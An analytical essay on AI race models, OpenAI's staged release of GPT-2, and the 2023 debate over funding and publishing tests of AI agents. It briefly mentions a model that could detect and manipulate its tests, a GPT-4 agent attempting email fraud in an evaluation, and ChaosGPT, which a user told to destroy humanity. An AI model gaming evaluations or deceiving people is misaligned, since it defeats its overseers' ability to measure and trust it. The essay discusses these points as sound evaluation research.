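*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) develops this possibility with a model of two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and that the harm from catastrophe would exceed the benefit of winning. If the harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it is somewhat smaller, each would pause if it could trust the other to do the same. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly equal, as in the older models. Uncertainty about who can build the technology makes a pause easier to sustain. A similar exercise by RAND, an American research organisation, suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. Much of the difference depends on how much states fear disaster compared with losing,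 which is one of the things warnings are meant to change.

### Races that take time

In the 2013 and 2023 models, capabilities are fixed and each side chooses its safety once. But real companies can watch each other and slow down if their rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

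Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the fastest possible development. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep to a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races. Between those limits, firms will race if they expect each other to, but can sustain a safe pace if they expect restraint. With α of 2, β of 1 and g of 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off keeping to a safe pace, but neither can achieve this alone.

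In that range secrecy is harmful. If rivals see a firm's new model only when it goes on sale, a firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g, where g is the speed of safe development as a fraction of full speed. With a six-month delay and safe development at half speed, the lead is three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. When the delay is too long, firms gain more by secretly speeding up than by holding back, and restraint collapses. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress early, perhaps through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. But however short the delay, two firms may still race if each expects the other to.

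Two months earlier, the same economists reached a more mixed result in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which looks at firms that can stop for good but may not notice at once when a rival has stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, stopping first gives up the lead with too little chance that the rival will follow in time, and both may race until disaster. Learning it faster usually helps. But when firms have only moderate trust that their rivals are rational, it can also tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. In that case, some increase in openness can prevent an early stop, while a larger increase makes it possible again.

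Findings about unreleased models are therefore more useful than the 2013 model implies. To judge whether a rival is keeping to a slower pace, a company needs to see what the rival has in the laboratory as well as what it sells. But it needs regular, comparable reports, because a single alarming result shows how far the rival has come but not whether the rival is slowing down.

The effect of a gap can also change over time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of that work, a larger gap increased the risk when enmity was high. Revealing that a bitter rival is far behind may therefore be less reassuring than the formula Δ/e suggests.

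### Boasts, regulators and investors

The 2013 and 2023 models assume that public information is true. But companies choose what to publish, and they have reasons to exaggerate their abilities to customers or understate them to regulators. Khrushchev's boasts show what can happen when a rival believes an exaggeration. Independent tests should reduce that danger, but an accurate test can still mislead if it covers only the tasks an AI model does best. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the choice of whether to disclose, and suggest studying it.

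Neither model includes a regulator. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a chance that a team's unsafe work is discovered, in which case nobody uses its products. Suppose two teams share a market worth 10 in each round, precautions cost 1, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. If both are careful, each earns 4. A team that cuts corners against a careful rival earns 6 if nobody can catch it, but only 3.6 on average if the chance of discovery is 40%. That risk removes the immediate gain from cutting corners, though a large enough prize for finishing first could still tempt the team. Published findings can help by raising the chance of discovery if they expose missing safeguards, but not if they show only how powerful a model is.

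The 2013 model also leaves out investors, although much of the worry about capability warnings concerns them. If they were added, their effect on safety would depend on which team they funded. In the pair with a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. If a published success brings the leader enough money to raise its capability by 0.1, the gap grows to 0.3 and the leader can maintain 0.6. If the news instead persuades investors to fund the laggard, and its capability rises by 0.1, the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the leader can maintain only 0.2.

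That calculation leaves out acceleration because its model does not include time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does include time, in a model of firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities, arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on how many firms are competing. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can spend them on precautions as well as speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to do more harm than good, since each would suffer the disaster whether or not it took part. An investment boom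 that follows a warning is therefore more dangerous if it creates new competitors than if it gives existing ones more money.

### Testing the theory on people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

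The experimenters had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that individual attitudes to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. The evidence about opponents is fairly strong, but the evidence about position is weaker because the main effect of being ahead was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first moves.

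This gives some support to the fear that news of a rival's progress leads competitors to cut corners, and casts doubt on the idea that those who fall behind give up. But unsafe players in the game endangered only themselves, whereas in the race models a disaster hurts everyone. Companies might also behave differently from individuals playing a short game.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with advanced language models as players and added races between more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which makes them poor substitutes for human players. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the maximum risk, so their results can't show whether secrecy would have made the players more careful. Testing that would require showing some players their rival's progress and hiding it from others.

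## GPT-2 in 2019: the first language model withheld as too dangerous

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it in full because it feared misuse. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so a good one can generate text. GPT-2 had learned from 8 million web pages and could continue an opening sentence for a page or more. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

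GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. It produced reasonable text in about half its attempts on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI published hand-picked samples but no test of whether the model would make a propagandist or a swindler more effective. OpenAI's warning was a forecast based on reading the model's output, so it was not a dangerous-capability finding in the modern sense.

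The words "too dangerous to release" spread through press coverage, as The Gradient's open letter *OpenAI* noted at the time. OpenAI used milder language, calling its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitting it was "not sure that it is the right decision today."

### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI published a technical paper and a version of GPT-2 about 8% of the full size. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that are required to run the model. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it settled on what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with each.

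Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. The sizes below are in parameters, which are roughly the same as weights.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, compared with 0.65 for the step before it, and OpenAI gave this as one reason for releasing the full model. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates that release to 5 November.

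By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*. It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but nobody writing the code to do it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible. They trained the model further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and it then produced propaganda for each cause. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's writing, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

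The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because for most of those nine months the public could use only the smaller versions and OpenAI mainly watched public forums. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) acknowledged in OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that governments and skilled criminals were much harder to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

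The same report contains a small example of an attention hazard. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the announcement had led people on the forums to discuss misuse. These people showed little understanding of the technology. As with al-Qaeda's interest in chemical weapons, publicity seems to have given people an idea they lacked the skill to carry out, though in this case the interest had declined by mid-May, three months after the announcement.

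### Who copied the model

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first outsiders to rebuild the full-sized model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June 2019, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours on it, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money. The true cost was much higher, because Google lent him the chips for free through a programme for researchers. Leahy planned to publish his model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

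In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy. They had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* estimated that the training would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and they too used computing that Google had donated. Their model scored about as well as OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried. OpenAI's withholding therefore delayed public access to a full-sized model by six months rather than nine.

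OpenAI's published method made it possible for the students to copy the model. Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they set out to replicate it because OpenAI had not released it, and that they wanted others to be able to build on it. They also argued that large models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. They followed OpenAI's technical paper in choosing their training data, collecting web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and other users had approved. They took the software for breaking text into pieces from OpenAI's release of its small model, and adapted the rest of the code from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. An entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, AVID (2023), concludes that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same.

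Several other groups also withheld their models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, by August the laboratory had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet released a full-sized copy. Grover's developers at first withheld their larger versions, and Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, withheld its large model. This was the kind of voluntary agreement that Szilard had wanted in 1939, and it failed for the reason Joliot had given, since one outside group willing to publish was enough to break it. OpenAI also couldn't find out who else was working on copies, and Solaiman and colleagues reported that they were largely unable to learn how far other replications had got, because laboratories kept unpublished work to themselves.

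But copying an existing model does not advance AI. If the GPT-2 publication sped up development, the likelier cause is a result in the technical paper. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that each tenfold increase in model size improved performance by roughly the same amount, which gave any company with enough chips a reason to build a bigger model. By August the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as large as OpenAI's. The paper would have been just as useful to Nvidia if OpenAI had never mentioned misuse.

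Such a delay also becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2024) reported that in May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest version of GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

On 22 July 2019, five months after the GPT-2 announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In its statement on the deal, OpenAI (2019) made no use of the warning about GPT-2, although the timing raises the suspicion that the alarm helped attract the money. The statement didn't name the model either, but it listed "writing text (2019)" as the latest in a series of yearly advances in AI, so GPT-2 was part of OpenAI's case for itself.

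Microsoft's own reasons appear in Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an internal email exchange from 12 June. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about how far Microsoft was behind Google in training models. He had dismissed the work of OpenAI and its rivals when they were competing to build game-playing systems, but took it more seriously when they used the same computing systems to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily replicate.

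His main example was BERT, a language model Google had published. Microsoft had the design but needed about six months to train its own copy, because its computing systems weren't good enough. During that time, Google was using the technology to improve its search engine and email software. Nadella replied that the email explained "why I want us to do this", and Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI.

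Much of the email is redacted, and the readable parts do not mention GPT-2. They show Microsoft spending money because Google was ahead, which is the racing response that the models in the previous section describe. But Scott had learned of Google's lead from its published model BERT, its products and Microsoft's own struggle to catch up, without anyone having to call BERT dangerous.

Accounts from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also explain Microsoft's investment without the GPT-2 warning. Nadella testified in May 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman Day 9* (2026). Channels TV's *Microsoft boss to testify on his role in OpenAI's founding* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers planned to use Microsoft emails from January 2018 to argue that the company paid only once a profit seemed possible.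 The redacted passages might still mention the warning, and the publicity could have raised OpenAI's standing with Microsoft in ways nobody recorded, but the available documents give no reason to think the warning was decisive.

### The charge of hype

Researchers almost immediately accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. On the day of the announcement, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called it a "win-win-win" for the laboratory in a tweet collected by Packt Hub. He thought the work was good but said that withholding the model inflated its importance, prevented replication and let OpenAI talk about saving the world. The AI researcher Anima Anandkumar wrote the next day that OpenAI was spreading hype and fear about a kind of model that other groups were also studying. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers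 as largely negative. Many said that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI's only motive for withholding it was media attention.

Calling GPT-2 "nothing special" was too harsh, since it set records on several standard tests without being trained for them. On one, which asks for the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 59% to 63%, while people score above 95%. These results showed real progress but hardly proved a new danger. The digital rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but took no position on whether it should have withheld the model.

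OpenAI sought attention. It gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration of the model while most researchers had only the small version (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). Both the first announcement and the final release ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. But OpenAI was not yet selling a product, and in July 2019 it wrote that building one would mean changing its focus. The publicity could help it recruit staff and impress investors, but it could not bring in customers. Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, also launched a product.

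OpenAI replied that the field needed practice. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in August 2019 that AI researchers would need historical examples of how to handle risky work, and that OpenAI was creating one. In the same article Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, questioned the fanfare. His institute had helped to build Grover and had released it cautiously, so he evidently did not object to caution itself. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient, defended OpenAI and argued that AI research could continue sustainably only if researchers considered misuse before releasing their models.

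### A misplaced worry or a useful rehearsal

OpenAI's leaders later agreed with part of the criticism. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when the company expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the concern "a misplaced worry". But he credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing each model, learning from how people use it, and adjusting before the next. He called this one of the most important things the company had worked out.

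Miles Brundage, who took part in the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected the 2025 account. He wrote on X that nobody had based the decision on a theory of sudden jumps, and that releasing the model in steps and sharing the lessons was already iterative deployment. He added that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution at the time. He was more worried that OpenAI was using GPT-2 to shift the burden of proof for future models, so that a company would keep releasing them until someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

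The staged release of GPT-2 had lasting effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend staged release, but also shows how easily it fails. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own computers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. For GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model through an online service. In a later comment to a US government agency, OpenAI explained this choice by quoting its earlier view that such a service was safer because the company could change access if harmful uses appeared. A company can also charge for an online service, so OpenAI's safety reasoning suited its commercial interests.

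OpenAI could have released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with research partners while making much more modest claims about the danger. Its public alarm may have helped persuade other laboratories to take the rehearsal seriously, but it also made the episode look like a failed prediction when little harm appeared. In June 2024, Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, warned against using imagined future risks to justify policy in the present, but stood by OpenAI's 2019 recommendation that governments monitor AI more systematically (quoted in Willison, 2024).

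People still cite GPT-2 when they dismiss later warnings. On 8 April 2026, as news spread that Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, a user posted a 2019 news story about GPT-2 to the technology forum Hacker News. A commenter in that thread, surprisetalk's *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release* (2026), listed GPT-2 first among what they saw as OpenAI's exaggerations. Two months later, a commenter in AbuAssar's thread *GPT-2* (2026) thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019, when nobody knew what effects fluent machine writing would have, but called the declaration that Mythos was dangerous a marketing gimmick.

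Such comments show that GPT-2 became a standard example for sceptics, but it may not have changed anyone's mind, since people who distrust AI companies could have found other reasons. It also didn't stop officials from acting, as the British government's letter to business leaders that April shows. Brundage's complaint suggests a more serious problem, that a company could cite its own false alarm as a reason to be less careful. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, saw a similar danger in remembering only that OpenAI "looked silly" without working out exactly why its decision was a mistake. One plausible reason is that OpenAI raised the alarm before anyone had measured how much GPT-2 would help a propagandist, and its partners' studies of misuse came only afterwards.

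## The 2023 decision to fund and publish tests of AI agents

In the summer of 2023 ARC Evals, the small research team that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about its tests of AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the results to the model. The team wanted to know when agents would be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Its results could help companies and governments prepare, but they could also persuade investors and engineers that agents were worth building.

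AI agents were weak in 2023. In one test, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model tried to trick a volunteer with a fraudulent email. It researched the target online and wrote a reasonable message, but the accompanying web page it made looked unconvincing, according to Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a foundation that funds research on AI risk. A full record of such an attempt would let officials see how close the agent came to succeeding, but it would also show a developer which step to fix.

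At the start of August, ARC Evals published a cautious account of its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It gave the number of agents that completed each task, which made it hard to compare models, and left out the transcripts, the agents' designs and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Paul Christiano, who ran the team's parent organisation, the Alignment Research Center, thought the team should eventually publish much more. He had explained why in July, in an online essay that the team asked him to write.

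### Christiano's case for openness

Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, results and impressions of what agents did well or badly. He would even have them share small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He accepted that this might bring more money into AI, but believed it would still reduce the risk considerably.

Christiano's argument starts from the danger of underestimating a model. A company that thinks its model is harmless will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful company may wrongly assume that its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust a test that the model could manipulate. Governments are unlikely to regulate a danger they don't believe in. He expected information about capabilities to influence policy more than investment or researchers' interests, unless AI caused a dramatic incident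 first.

He also thought that the people who speed up AI had the least to learn from published tests, because they work with language models every day and already have a good feel for them, unlike officials and academics in other fields. This argument is persuasive about engineers but less so about the people who pay them. Microsoft's chief technology officer didn't take language models seriously until his company struggled to copy Google's, and most investors know less about the technology than he did.

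Christiano responded to the worry about investors by arguing that extra enthusiasm has diminishing returns. Many people were already building AI as fast as they could, limited by shortages of chips and trained staff, so doubling the number of enthusiasts would not double the speed of progress. He thought clear evidence had a stronger effect on policy, because officials and companies tend to wait for agreement before they act. He also doubted that inventions depended much on publicity. Within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, several users had independently discovered "chain of thought", in which a model reasons in writing before it answers.

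### One day now for half a day later

In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were spending only millions on turning those models into agents, Christiano reasoned, many cheap improvements remained to be made. He called this an overhang. Once agents became profitable, investment would surge and developers would make all these improvements quickly, when the underlying models were already powerful. If publicity attracted some of that money earlier, developers would make some of the improvements while models were still weak, and progress would be slower later.

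He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day now, through better agents, would give back about half a day later, though he was open to anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day. He also guessed that an extra day later would be worth about twice as much as a day now, and perhaps far more. By then more researchers would be working on the risks, they could experiment on models that resembled the dangerous ones, and governments would be paying closer attention.

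If r is the number of days given back and v is the value of each one compared with a day now, the net value of one day's acceleration is

r × v − 1.

Christiano's figures give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so by his central guesses acceleration does no net good or harm. The table shows how the result changes with other guesses, in units of one present day.

| Days given back later | Later day worth 1 | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
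|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

Acceleration is a net gain only if r is greater than 1/v. If there was no overhang, r is 0 and acceleration is a pure loss, however valuable the later days are. Christiano therefore leaned only slightly in favour of speeding up agents, and said he would hesitate to do it on purpose.

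He was much more confident about publishing. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times the harm from the resulting acceleration, and he thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and better understanding would cut it by a fifth, to 8%. At his ratio, the acceleration would add back 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, leaving the risk at 8.2% to 8.4%. But if companies and officials largely ignore what they learn, and understanding cuts the risk by only a fiftieth, to 9.8%, the same acceleration would bring it back to between 10% and 10.2%, no lower than without publishing.

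A mistake about the overhang could also remove much of the margin. If each day of acceleration gives back 0.4 of a day, and the time given back is worth double, the net loss is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 of a day. If it gives back nothing, the loss is a whole day, five times as much. A ratio of 5 would then fall to 1, and a ratio of 10 to 2. Christiano did not derive his ratio this way, so the calculation shows only how sensitive such an estimate can be.

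He told people who saw silence as the cautious choice that neither silence nor sharing was safe by default, because keeping the public ignorant could also end in catastrophe. He agreed that a small group shouldn't take a risk that most informed people opposed. But he believed that most AI safety researchers favoured sharing, and said he would become more sceptical of it if he learned otherwise.

### Asking 47 people

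Within weeks, Ajeya Cotra asked those researchers a similar question. Cotra oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants for research into what AI could do, and she wanted to fund harder tests of agents. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. She worried that she might be wrong in a way that other people could see.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why good intentions aren't enough here. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. Probably only four governments knew it in the late 1970s, and all had kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear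 secrecy was doing more harm.

In their model, each person estimates the value of a step with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single person then has a 16% chance of acting by mistake. With N people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.84^N,

which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate decide.

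People can protect themselves by pooling what they know or by requiring a higher estimated value before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad ideas are equally common, and their values vary about as much as the errors in people's estimates, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54, and four people only on one above 1. Cotra chose the simpler check of asking experienced people whether they wanted to stop her.

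For *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (an RFP, or request for proposals, is a funder's invitation to apply for grants), Cotra (2023) wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on reducing AI risk for years, and 30 replied. Eleven thought the funding would do more good than harm, 14 leaned that way, four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose the firmly negative answer. Their first instincts were less settled, since 16 liked the idea at once but 11 felt torn.

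Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, a majority (25 of the 47) would still have been in favour. It matters more that Cotra picked the 47 herself, although she tried to include academics, company employees, policy specialists and people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about AI.

When Cotra published the results, one reader objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had great influence over funding in the field, and her email opened by saying that she wanted to launch the programme and gave her view that the benefits outweighed the harm. The replies were not anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to agree, though nobody can tell how many did so for that reason. Cotra was also married to Christiano, one of the respondents. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals from applying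 for the money.

Even if the survey had been anonymous, respondents may have shared the same mistakes. The model of the curse assumes that people make separate mistakes, which tend to cancel out when they pool their judgments. Most respondents rated their own views as independent, but many of them moved in the same circles and had read the same arguments. If they shared a mistake about the overhang, for example, 25 votes in favour would be little better evidence than a few. The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not defying her colleagues, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

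Some of the support was also conditional. Oliver Habryka, who leaned positive, thought the programme would probably do good if it paid for training runs costing less than about $1 million, but would be bad if it paid for a $5 million run that trained advanced models on a large variety of games. Jonathan Uesato was confident about Cotra's plan, and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous abilities, which are less useful for advancing AI in general.

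The foundation went ahead in November 2023. It acknowledged in its announcement that the tests might accelerate dangerous AI, and it refused applications whose main purpose was to design better agents. It had given out $25 million by the time the programme closed in July 2024.

The funding call also shows why it is hard to warn about AI capabilities without speeding up their development. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, including some that would take an expert several hours. It preferred scores that would rise gradually as agents improved, for instance by giving partial credit, so that nobody would be taken by surprise. Developers want the same things from a test, because realistic tasks show what customers might pay for and gradual scores show whether a change to the agent helped. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder to train on them, but also harder for outsiders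 to check the results.

### If nobody acts on the warning

Nate Soares of MIRI answered "no idea" and gave Cotra the most serious reason for doubt. He agreed that knowing what models can do is more or less necessary, but feared that the tests would miss the real problems and create a false sense of security. He also feared that even good tests would not help much, because nobody had a workable plan for what to do when a model proved dangerous. He expected developers either to carry on regardless or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. He would rather have put the effort into setting hard limits on AI capabilities immediately and used tests to check that developers obeyed them.

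This challenges the weakest part of Christiano's estimate, because a finding's harms and benefits depend on different kinds of response. A single investor impressed by a test can fund a company the next day. Precautions usually require a company to give up revenue or a government to pass a rule, and often require rivals to do the same. So a finding may speed up AI development even if it leads to no precautions.

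Commenters on Christiano's essay mostly accepted his conclusion but disputed parts of his reasoning. Habryka thought sharing results was still good overall, but he rejected Christiano's claim that agents, because they worked in small steps that people could understand, were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He predicted that companies would get better results by training models directly on long, complicated tasks, and that such models would be hard to inspect. Another commenter feared that companies would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' own tests, and proposed publishing only the highest score on each task without naming the model. A third pointed out that investing in agents now would also teach people how to build better ones later, so less of the time lost now would be regained.

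Someone else thought it mattered most whether other people were about to try the same thing anyway. In 2023 an anonymous user had told an agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. The agent failed, but a careful team that tried something similar first, in a controlled setting, would have added knowledge and very little danger. A team that built a much better version than anyone else was planning would create some of the risk it wanted to measure. Evaluators can't always know which of these they are doing, because they often have to improve an agent to find out what its model can do.

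In a later discussion, *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, started by Charlie_Guthmann (2026), Michael Dickens argued that benchmarks, or standard tests, speed up AI. Commenters said that benchmarks do this by giving companies a target and a ranking to top, helping engineers see what works, and making progress visible to investors. One commenter added that the people with power ignore the alarming results. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently found that their latest models might have crossed thresholds for dangerous abilities, and had released them anyway.

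That example is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the companies' own policies allow them to release a model that crosses a threshold once they have added stronger safeguards. To show that a company ignored a finding, a critic would have to show that it didn't add the safeguards or that they didn't work. But the complaint is fair if the tests were meant to stop companies from building such models at all.

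The activist Holly Elmore argued in *I do admit, it's not obvious developing this is helping?* that no scientific result would replace political campaigning, because the public and lawmakers know too little about AI to draw conclusions from a score. She said findings would have to come with recommended policies and a way to enforce them. Jim Babcock replied that experts also need the tests to understand what is happening. The two views are compatible, but Babcock's defence is narrower than Christiano's, which relied on changing policy as well as informing specialists.

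Defenders of benchmarks say that any rule triggered by dangerous capabilities needs a way to measure them. In *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that officials who doubt AI's potential may still agree to a rule that applies only if a future model passes some test. Others said that companies already had plenty of private tests, so public ones mainly helped everyone else. One participant who thought benchmarks could win over doubters also acknowledged that a doubter who comes to believe in AI may decide to fund it.

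The same debate touched on a comparison between AI evaluators and the cancer researchers whom tobacco companies used to spread confusion. The comparison is attributed to Connor Leahy, the former student who had rebuilt GPT-2. It fits tests that wrongly reassure people but fits poorly when tests make AI look more powerful, since tobacco companies did not fund research to advertise how strongly cigarettes affect the body.

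By 2026, some people who had built the tests had changed their minds. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that measurements of general ability help investors and AI companies more than they help the public. Its main example is METR's time-horizon graph, which tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete. The author is unsure of the overall effect, accepts that governments may be using the information well, and still supports tests that push developers in a particular direction. For example, testing whether people can monitor a model's reasoning encourages companies to keep that reasoning visible.

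The decision to publish is better judged separately for each kind of test than for all of them at once. A company gains little by showing that its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and it can use the result to learn what to block. Tests of software engineering or AI research measure skills that companies want to sell or use themselves. Hacking tests fall in between, because the same skill helps both attackers and the businesses that pay for protection. The case against publication is strongest for tests of general ability, which were also the ones Christiano and Cotra most wanted.

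### What has held up since 2023

Agents have improved a great deal, but the overhang argument explains only part of this. It implied that developers could get much more out of existing language models by investing in the software around them, and some could. One commenter on Christiano's essay cited Voyager, an agent whose carefully designed software let a language model play the game Minecraft far better than a simpler agent did. But new training made a larger difference. From late 2024, companies used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering.

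Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures. Progress on three of them sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. It allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not focused their new training on such conditions, though it also had too little earlier data to be sure.

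Low investment was therefore probably not the main constraint in 2023. Developers lacked a training method that made agents reliable, and spending more on the software around GPT-4 would not have supplied one. Once they had the method, money mattered a great deal, because they could apply the method to whatever kinds of work they chose. Christiano had allowed for something like this when he wrote that technical factors might matter more than investment. But he had also guessed, in reply to Habryka, that training agents directly on whole tasks would make only a marginal difference, and Habryka's forecast was better on that point.

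If money was not holding agents back, publicity in 2023 can have brought them forward only slightly, so publishing did little harm. But it would also have used up few easy gains, so later progress would have slowed only slightly in return. Progress then sped up, which doesn't rule out that publishing made it slower than it would have been, since progress might have been even faster if developers had ignored agents until 2025 and then rushed in. But it does mean that nobody can cite a slowdown as evidence for this effect.

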